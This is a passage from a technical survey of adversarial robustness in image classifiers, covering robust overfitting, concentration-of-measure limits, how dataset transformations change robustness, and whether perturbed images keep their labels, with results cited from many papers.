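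The removal experiment is the more direct test, and it is evidence against hard examples being the only cause. But it doesn't show that easy examples are harmful in themselves. Yu and colleagues found that most of the damage came from examples whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped. When a network memorises a difficult example, the example's loss falls from high to low, so the two groups may partly contain the same images at different times. Ignoring every example once its loss is low also stops the network from fitting the training set more closely, so it works somewhat like early stopping.

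Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that a network loses robustness when it stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps to distinguish a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck", which increases the training loss when the label gives "car" all the probability. They measured how much the network's evidence for different classes overlapped on attacked images. The overlap grew until the network was most robust, after 108 of 200 training passes, and then shrank. With softer labels from a second network, both the overlap and the robustness lasted. This account can explain why softer labels help even when the original labels are correct. However, softer labels could also help by reducing label noise, and the experiment does not separate the two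 explanations.

Robust overfitting is mild or absent when ε is small. All these accounts can fit that observation, so it isn't evidence for one over another. The cause was still an open question in May 2026, when *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) listed both sharp loss landscapes and memorisation as key factors.

A model can fit its perturbed training data perfectly and still do well on new adversarial data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that if the classes are well separated, the labels are reliable and ε is small enough, infinitely many networks fit the training data under attack and also have a low adversarial error on new data. The proof doesn't show that training finds these networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that, for a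 simplified two-layer vision transformer, adversarial training does reach a good solution when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation.

### Stopping early and adding data

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the decline. Choosing the stopping point by the test error would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those instead. This gave a smaller network an adversarial test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best checkpoint. They compared it with other remedies on the same kind of network, choosing the best setting for each:

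| Remedy | Lowest adversarial test error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early, using held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (at the chosen stop) |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Adding extra data was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping. It had to be combined with early stopping because, late in training, the error varied widely from one pass over the training data to the next.

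The method in the last row comes from several 2019 papers, including *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). An ordinary classifier first learns from the labelled images, then guesses labels for 500,000 small unlabelled images from the internet. Adversarial training then uses both sets. The Gaussian example shows why guessed labels can be good enough. A single labelled input already gives a classifier that is right more than 99.99% of the time on natural inputs. The learner still lacks a precise estimate of μ, and inputs with guessed labels improve that estimate almost as much as inputs with true labels.

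*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) proves that in a simple model of this kind, unlabelled examples are as useful as labelled ones up to a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave. The extra images need not come from D. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports substantial gains on CIFAR-10 from cheaply collected images outside the original dataset.

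Researchers now also generate the extra images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used up to 50 million of these images for CIFAR-10 and found that adding more was still important. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that quality matters as well as quantity, and cites a scaling-law study in which robustness levels off near 90%.

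A shortage of information alone can't easily explain why generated images help. If a generator learns only from the CIFAR-10 training set, its images contain no information about D beyond that set and the generator's built-in assumptions. In the Gaussian model, a learner would gain nothing by estimating μ from its examples and then sampling new points from the estimate. So where generated images help, part of the gap must come from how networks use their training images. A larger supply of varied images may help mainly because it is harder to memorise.

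## What does adversarial accuracy measure?

Adversarial accuracy depends on how close natural images are to inputs the model misclassifies, whereas clean accuracy depends on how often the model misclassifies the natural images themselves. Adversarial accuracy can look like a stricter version of clean accuracy because both are shares of the same test images.

### Distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both in terms of the error set E, which contains every input on which the model's answer is wrong. For a perturbed image, a wrong answer is again any label other than the original image's. Let d(x, E) be the distance, in the chosen norm, from an image x to the nearest point of E. An adversary with limit ε can fool the model on x exactly when d(x, E) is at most ε. This gives three quantities:

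clean error = P_{x ∼ D} [ x ∈ E ]

corruption error = P_{x ∼ q} [ x ∈ E ]

adversarial accuracy = P_{x ∼ D} [ d(x, E) > ε ]

Here q is the distribution of images after random corruption, such as added noise. Both error rates measure the probability a distribution gives to E, while adversarial accuracy measures how far natural images lie from E.

A model's errors can be rare and still be close to every input. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and all have the same label. A model errs on ten intervals, each 0.0001 long, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Its clean accuracy is 99.9%, but every point on the line is within 0.05 of an error, so its adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.05 is 0%. If the errors instead formed a single interval from 0 to 0.001, clean accuracy would still be 99.9%, but adversarial accuracy at the same ε would be 94.9%.

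Adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. A published figure is one point on this curve, and the curves of two models can cross. For example, a model that errs on every input from 0 to 0.1 has an adversarial accuracy of 89.9% at ε = 0.001, compared with 97.9% for the model with ten scattered errors. At ε = 0.05, the first model has 85% and the second has 0%.

### What errors in noise imply

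On a line, errors must be scattered to be close to every input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single flat boundary is enough. Suppose E is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. A clean image x₀ lies at Euclidean distance d from the boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. The model errs when it exceeds d, so the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

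d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noise as a whole has a length of about σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. The model therefore withstands 99% of random changes of length 5.54 but fails under a well-chosen change 24 times shorter. In three dimensions the typical noise would have a length of only 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than the typical noisy point.

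The distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as errors in noise become rarer. With the same σ, an error rate of one in a billion still leaves an error at distance 0.60.

Adversarial accuracy also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁, so an input at Euclidean distance d from the boundary is at ℓ∞ distance d‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. If all 3,072 weights are equal in size, a Euclidean distance of 0.23 becomes an ℓ∞ distance of about 1/255. If only one weight is nonzero, it becomes 0.23, or about 59/255. With the usual limit of 8/255, the adversary fools the first classifier but not the second, although both have the same error rate in noise and the same Euclidean distance to an error.

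Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time and then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the linear prediction. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from the networks' errors in noise, so no strange properties of the decision boundary are needed to explain them. Of these networks, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicted. The formula did not fit an adversarially trained MNIST network at all, because that network had become more robust to small perturbations without improving in noise.

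The formula can also give a misleading distance for a single image. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

### Error sets of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality replaces the assumption of a flat boundary with a guarantee for error sets of any shape. Let q be the distribution of noisy copies of x₀, and let E be any set with probability μ under q. Write E_ε for all points within Euclidean distance ε of E. Then

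q(E_ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

with equality when E is a half-space. Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space therefore has the fewest noisy images near it. Setting the right-hand side to ½ shows that, for μ below ½, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as before, but it is now an upper limit that no model can exceed.

The guarantee applies to noisy images, and the clean image x₀ may be much further from an error. Suppose the model errs on all images more than 5.71 from x₀ and no others. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, it errs on about 1% of noisy copies. The typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, within the limit of 0.23, while x₀ is 5.71 away. The inequality alone therefore doesn't show that natural images have errors nearby.

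Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the upper limit set by the inequality. In all five, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was already close to that limit. Near the limit, a model can become more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. For example, a median distance above 0.5 at σ = 0.1 requires an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the error rate in noise, which accounted for most of the increase in distance from noisy images to errors.

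### Two concentric spheres

To get a guarantee for natural inputs, we need to know their distribution, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented one. Inputs are points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres to predict which sphere each point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. The paper then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, projecting each step back onto that sphere so that every input the attack tried could occur naturally and had an undisputed label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. For comparison, the closest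 two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

The geometry of spheres explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. To keep errors as far as possible from other points, a model should gather them all in a cap around one pole. A cap with 1% of the surface has to reach down to a height of 2.33/√500 = 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 away from it. In general, the average distance to an error is at most about

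−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

for any model with error rate μ. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires lowering the error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million.

The paper, also titled *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. All 60 came close to the limit for their error rates, so their errors were about as far from typical points as possible. On these data, the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

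One of the designs was simple enough to inspect because its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, 325 of the coefficients were outside this range, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. For a typical point, the errors from coefficients that are too large and too small cancel in the sum. An adversary can prevent this by moving the point toward a single axis whose coefficient is wrong. With unlimited training data, the same design learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples, so high dimension alone does not make them inevitable.

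### Limits for other distributions

The argument extends to any space in which slightly widening a set makes it cover almost all of the space. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that if a model in such a space has a fixed error rate, such as 1%, small perturbations can turn almost any input into one the model gets wrong.

Suppose that widening any set with at least half the probability by a distance b leaves out less than 1% of the probability. Take an error set E with probability 1% and widen it by b. If the widened set had less than half the probability, the inputs outside it would have more than half, and widening those by b would cover more than 99%. But they are all further than b from E, so widening them would miss E entirely and cover at most 99%, which is a contradiction. The widened error set therefore has at least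 half the probability, and widening it by b again covers more than 99%, so almost every input is within 2b of an error.

Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. Spheres and Gaussian distributions have it, and so do inputs made of many independent components. It is less clear whether natural images have it, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a limit for images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and so for points in an n-dimensional cube. Consider a class whose label the model gives to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube and larger otherwise. Then the share of the class that the model gets wrong, either immediately or after a Euclidean change of at most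 ε, is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

The fraction is an upper limit on the volume of the region where the model answers correctly and no error is within ε. Multiplying this volume by U gives the maximum probability the class can have in that region.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.97% of the class is vulnerable, even though the CIFAR-10 cube has a diagonal of 55. But the result depends heavily on U. If the class fills a cube with sides of 0.9 instead of 1, U exceeds 10¹⁴⁰, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 7. Real images of one class occupy far less of the cube than that.

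The same formula applies to the ℓ∞ norm, but it is much weaker there. At ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U = 1. This weakness comes from the cube itself, because some sets grow very slowly in that norm. For example, if a model divides the cube by whether one pixel's value exceeds ½, changing every pixel by 8/255 can move an image across the boundary only if that pixel's value is within 8/255 of ½.

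Shafahi and colleagues also separated the effect of the number of pixels from that of image complexity. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies Euclidean distances by b. They proved that the best achievable robustness grows by the same factor, so the extra dimensions do not make the task fundamentally harder. CIFAR-10 images have about as many pixel values as digits enlarged to 56 × 56, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which they expect to be less tightly packed. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the limits depend on the data, the strength of the adversary and the metric.

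### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. If every class has such a region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. In one of their examples on a sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole and its density rises to infinity there, so the limits of Shafahi and colleagues do not apply. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the surface. Almost all of it is near the equator, far from the first class, and a flat boundary separates the two robustly. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are concentrated in this way, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs.

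We can test this on real images by searching for a set that contains a given share of them and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If every such set has many images nearby, every model with that error rate is vulnerable. On MNIST, *Adversarial Spheres* describes a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

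Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched more systematically, using sets that consist of everything outside a collection of boxes around dense clusters of images. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found even better sets by searching only half-spaces. For CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, their results compare with the network of Mądry and colleagues as follows:

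| Error set | Share of images inside it | Share inside or within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Outside boxes, similar clean error | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Outside boxes, lower clean error | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Half-space | 5.2% | 6.3% |

A classifier that was wrong only in that half-space would have an adversarial accuracy of 93.7%, so concentration of measure does not imply that a CIFAR-10 model with a 5% error rate must be vulnerable at 8/255. But these searches show only that a suitable error set exists. Building the classifier would require the true label of every input outside that set, and nobody knows whether a training method could find such a classifier.

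Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that such a search ignores the labels. For two Gaussian clouds, the set with the fewest neighbours is a half-space on the far side of one cloud, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real models tend to err on images whose labels people disagree about. When Zhang and Evans allowed only sets with that much disagreement, their estimates of the highest possible adversarial accuracy fell well below the earlier ones. The revised estimates apply only to models that make the kinds of errors current models make.

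Researchers still use isoperimetry, for example in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), but it now plays a smaller role in explaining failures on real images. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limit for spheres as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

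### The same pictures with different pixel values

If robustness depends on how the data are arranged in space, then rearranging the data should change it, even when the task stays the same. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui et al., 2019) begins with a case where this is easy to prove. Inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and the label depends on whether the first pixel value exceeds ½. A perfect classifier has an adversarial accuracy of 93.7% at ε = 8/255, since only inputs within ε of the boundary are at risk. The inputs can then be rearranged, without merging any, so that the label depends on whether the sum of all n values exceeds n/2. A perfect classifier still has 100% clean accuracy, but for n = 3,072 its adversarial accuracy is practically zero, because the sum has a standard deviation of 16 and the adversary can shift it by about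 96.

Ding and colleagues then altered real datasets in ways that left the pictures recognisable. They smoothed the edges of MNIST digits, which creates more grey pixels, and saturated CIFAR-10 images, which pushes every colour value towards 0 or 1. At saturation level 16, for instance, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, using ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

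| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Adversarial accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest smoothing | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, reduced saturation (level 1) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
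| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and saturation level 16, clean accuracy under ordinary training fell by about 2 points while adversarial accuracy rose by 36. The last row is weaker evidence because its lower clean accuracy suggests that complete saturation removes useful information.

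A dataset can be harder to classify but easier to classify robustly. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothes, ordinary training gave 92.7% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 65.3% adversarial accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the images to outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% and adversarial accuracy rose to 86.6%.

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for the effect of saturation on adversarial accuracy but left the cause open. Values near 0 or 1 leave the adversary less room, because a perturbed value has to stay between 0 and 1, but removing that restriction hardly changed the results. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, and this distance did tend to rise with adversarial accuracy. However, when they rescaled different versions of MNIST to have the same distance between classes, the share of predictions that adversarially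 trained networks kept unchanged under attack still ranged from 91.3% to 98.6% across versions.

Much milder changes also affect adversarial accuracy. Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure would, barely changed clean accuracy under ordinary training but changed adversarial accuracy considerably, even though the networks were trained on the altered images. Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on the model, the data distribution, the norm and ε, and changing any one of them can change it greatly, even if clean accuracy stays the same.

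## Are perturbed inputs still natural data, and do they keep their labels?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs do occur in natural data, but with extremely low probability. Many later researchers held that such inputs lie outside the natural data. The disagreement is about the support of D, the region of input space to which D gives some probability. Perturbed photographs would appear in a large enough test set if they lie inside this region, and in no test set if they lie outside it. Researchers who place them outside usually add the manifold assumption, that natural images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values, and that a perturbation moves an image off it.

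A finite sample can't show whether an image is impossible under the natural distribution or just extremely unlikely. If the camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 to each colour value, every possible image has a nonzero probability density. But a speckle that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, in a pattern no real scene produces, divides that density by about exp(3,072 × 4²/2) = exp(24,576), a number with more than 10,000 digits. Samples can still show whether perturbed inputs, as a group, follow a different distribution from natural ones.

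### Telling two samples apart

A model's drop in accuracy on perturbed inputs is evidence that their distribution differs from that of natural inputs. If perturbations preserve the true label, and that label depends only on the input, then a model must have the same accuracy on two identical distributions of inputs. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on natural images and less than 5% on images perturbed against it, so the two distributions must differ in at least 90% of their probability. An ideal detector could therefore classify single images as natural or perturbed with about 95% accuracy by flagging every image that the network gets wrong, but this would require the true labels, which a real detector doesn't have.

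Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, made a similar argument and then looked for the difference with a statistical test. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within and between two samples:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are natural inputs, z and z′ are suspect ones, and the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. If the suspect inputs follow the natural distribution, the three terms cancel. The tester repeatedly pools the two samples and splits them at random to estimate how large the MMD gets by chance.

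On MNIST, the test rejected in all 200 repetitions with just 50 digits altered by a single gradient step of 0.275. It needed 100 digits to detect an attack that changed only a few pixels, and even with 500 it missed an attack on a decision tree that changed about one pixel per image. However, the test responds to any shift. Mirrored digits had an MMD of 0.306 from the training data, compared with 0.281 for digits attacked with a step of 0.07.

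Such a test fails once the attacker takes it into account, because the test statistic is also a function of the input. The perturbation set usually contains many changes that fool the model, and the attacker can search for one that also keeps the statistic low. The test constrains only the properties it measures, and the attacker chooses the perturbation knowing what those are. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that attacks using heavier optimisation defeat their approach.

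A test that finds no difference doesn't show that the inputs are natural, though. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and confirmed that the original test missed them. They blamed the test's kernel, which compared raw pixels and had not been tuned, and its threshold, which assumed independent inputs even though an attacker may make several from one image. They did find a difference when they computed similarity from a trained classifier's internal features, tuned the kernel for detection, and used a resampling method that allows for dependence.

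These tests need many inputs. In *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an MMD test on internal features detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues added two statistics, one for how widely the features spread and one for how they vary when Gaussian noise is added to the image. With these, the method almost always detected attacked batches of ten at ε = 4/255, and it also withstood an adaptive attack that they designed. But it classifies batches rather than individual images, and they warn that a harmless shift affecting the same statistics may trigger it.

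### Errors on the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with a known manifold so that they could measure where perturbed images lie relative to natural ones. The dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine all 784 pixels. Stutz and colleagues attacked a network with ε = 0.3 and then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each perturbed image. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

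This supports the view that adversarial inputs lie outside the data, but it doesn't explain why they fool the network. On average, less than 1% (6/784) of a random perturbation's squared length lies along a six-dimensional manifold, so random noise leaves the manifold just as steeply. Networks tolerate far more random noise than adversarial change, so being off the manifold can't be enough to make an input adversarial.

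Nor is it necessary. Let z be the numbers that describe an image and let dec be the decoder, the function that draws the image from them. Stutz and colleagues attacked z instead of the pixels:

max_ζ L(θ; dec(z + ζ), y), with every entry of ζ at most 0.3 in size

Any ζ the attack chooses produces an image that the program could have drawn. The true manifold is unknown for handwritten characters and pictures of clothes, so a generative network trained for each class served as the decoder. The attack found errors on every dataset, although these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

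As Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the network was adversarially trained. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors found by deliberate search. *Adversarial Spheres* gives an extreme case, in which an attack that stayed on the sphere found errors too rare to appear among 20 million test points.

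### Learning from perturbations alone

A perturbed image can be unnatural as a whole even if the perturbation contains patterns that also occur in natural images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* tested this with training sets that look entirely mislabelled. For example, the researchers slightly changed an image of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on natural images with their correct labels.

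The new class was random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, where every dog became a "cat", for example. The second dataset in the table is a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on natural images, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
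| Perturbed towards a class fixed by rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a fixed rule pairs the visible content of each class with the wrong label. A network that had learned from the visible dogs would label natural dogs "cat" and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the perturbations.

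The paper attributes this to non-robust features in natural images. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f(x) is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data distribution D, and robust if that average stays positive when an adversary perturbs each x to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats could be useful without being robust. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using this texture, and an attack can add it to a photograph of a dog.

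The paper reports two qualifications. Goh showed that in the random version, a little visible evidence for the new label leaks into the images, and a network can get some of its accuracy from this leak. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about natural images. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either real patterns in the data or quirks of a single network.

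### Borrowed labels

D does not determine the label of an input outside its support, because the probability of "cat" given x is defined only for an x that can occur. The correct label must therefore come from another source. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assume a labelling oracle, a function that gives any input the label people would give it, or a special "garbage" value if people could not label it. The usual adversarial risk uses no oracle and assigns x + δ the label y of the original input x.

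Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature, which differ in how they treat this label. Let h(x) be the model's answer and c(x) the true class. The attacker succeeds on x if some x′ within ε of it satisfies

- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), under the error-region definition;
- h(x′) ≠ h(x), under the prediction-change definition;
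- h(x′) ≠ c(x), under the corrupted-instance definition.

The adversarial risk with the 0–1 loss and inherited labels follows the corrupted-instance definition.

The definitions come apart when the true class changes inside the ball. Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the true class is + above 0 and − elsewhere. The input is x = 0.5 and ε = 1, so the attacker can reach anything from −0.5 to 1.5. Each model below answers + above its own threshold:

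| Model's threshold | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always right) | safe | fooled | fooled |
| 0.2 | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| −1 | fooled | safe | safe |
| 2 | fooled | safe | fooled |

The perfect model fails under two of the three definitions because its prediction correctly changes when the attacker moves the input across 0. The model with threshold −1 passes those two because it predicts + throughout the ball, even where the true label is −. The model with threshold 2 passes the prediction-change test because its prediction is constant within the ball, although it misclassifies x itself.

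If the true class is constant throughout the ball, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. For the prediction-change definition to agree too, the model must also classify x correctly. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the attacked input is misclassified and that a perfect model has no adversarial risk. They accept that the other two can serve as approximations when c(x′) is unknown, as it usually is for images.

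The number of changes an attacker needs can depend greatly on which definition of an adversarial example is used. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs of random bits and rules that output "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires five particular bits, and the model has learned a rule that requires those five and 95 others. About 50 of the model's 100 bits are 0 in a typical input, so the attacker must flip about 50 bits to change the model's answer. To make the model's answer wrong, the attacker only has to set the five bits in the true rule to 1, which takes 2.5 flips on average. The correct answer is then "yes", but the model still outputs "no". FIND-S, a simple classic learning algorithm, often produces rules that require extra bits like this.

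### Asking people about the label

The usual limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is supposed to be too small to change what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came to doubt this after asking why adversarial accuracy was still so far below clean accuracy. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the adversarial loss. For N parameters and M generated images of perfect quality, it is

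loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/M^0.23 + 0.48

With the largest N and M in that range, the first two terms are about 0.06 and 0.14. Halving the first takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. The remaining 0.48 is constant, whatever N and M are. A separate straight-line fit, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, gives an adversarial accuracy of 89.8% at a loss of 0.48, which is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

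The plateau is an extrapolation that requires the fits to hold well beyond the best networks measured, since an accuracy of 74% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69 on the same line. Another formula in the paper gives a loss floor of 0.52, which would mean a plateau of about 87%. By the paper's estimate, even reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the remaining errors of their best network, which had an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack and so misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team classified these attacked images and marked each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

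Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. The researchers call 39% of these deceptive, because most raters made the same mistake as the network. In the others, nobody could clearly make out the labelled object. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy is 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

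That correction is only approximate. An image is counted as invalid because of the one perturbation the attack returned, but a different perturbation of the same image might fool the network without hiding the object. The network's accuracy against label-preserving changes remains 73.71% if such a perturbation exists for all 727 images, and rises to 81.0% (8,098 out of 10,000) if it exists for none of them.

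Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images. They showed people only the 2,629 images that the network got wrong and assumed that people would label the other 7,371 correctly. The estimate implies that people averaged about 64% on the images they saw. GPT-4 correctly labeled 44% of those images, or 85.31% of all 10,000 under the same assumption.

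The human estimate is close to the predicted plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both. The agreement may be partly due to chance. People did about 25% better on the unaltered versions but still made mistakes on them, and those mistakes would account for three or four of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so the result can overstate how well people would withstand an attack designed for them, as the paper acknowledges. The count of 727 is also rough because it relies on three raters from one team.

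The finding that some attacked images lose their labels is better supported, because earlier experiments point the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, in which small perturbations of ImageNet pictures fooled people, and did so more easily when they were made against a robust network. Perturbations made against ordinary networks had previously fooled people only when they had little time to look. This fits the experiment on non-robust features. Faint patterns that people don't notice can fool an ordinary network, so an attack on it doesn't need to alter the object. To fool a network that doesn't respond to those patterns, an attacker has little choice but to alter the things people look at. The labels that attacked images inherit from the originals therefore become less reliable as models become more robust.

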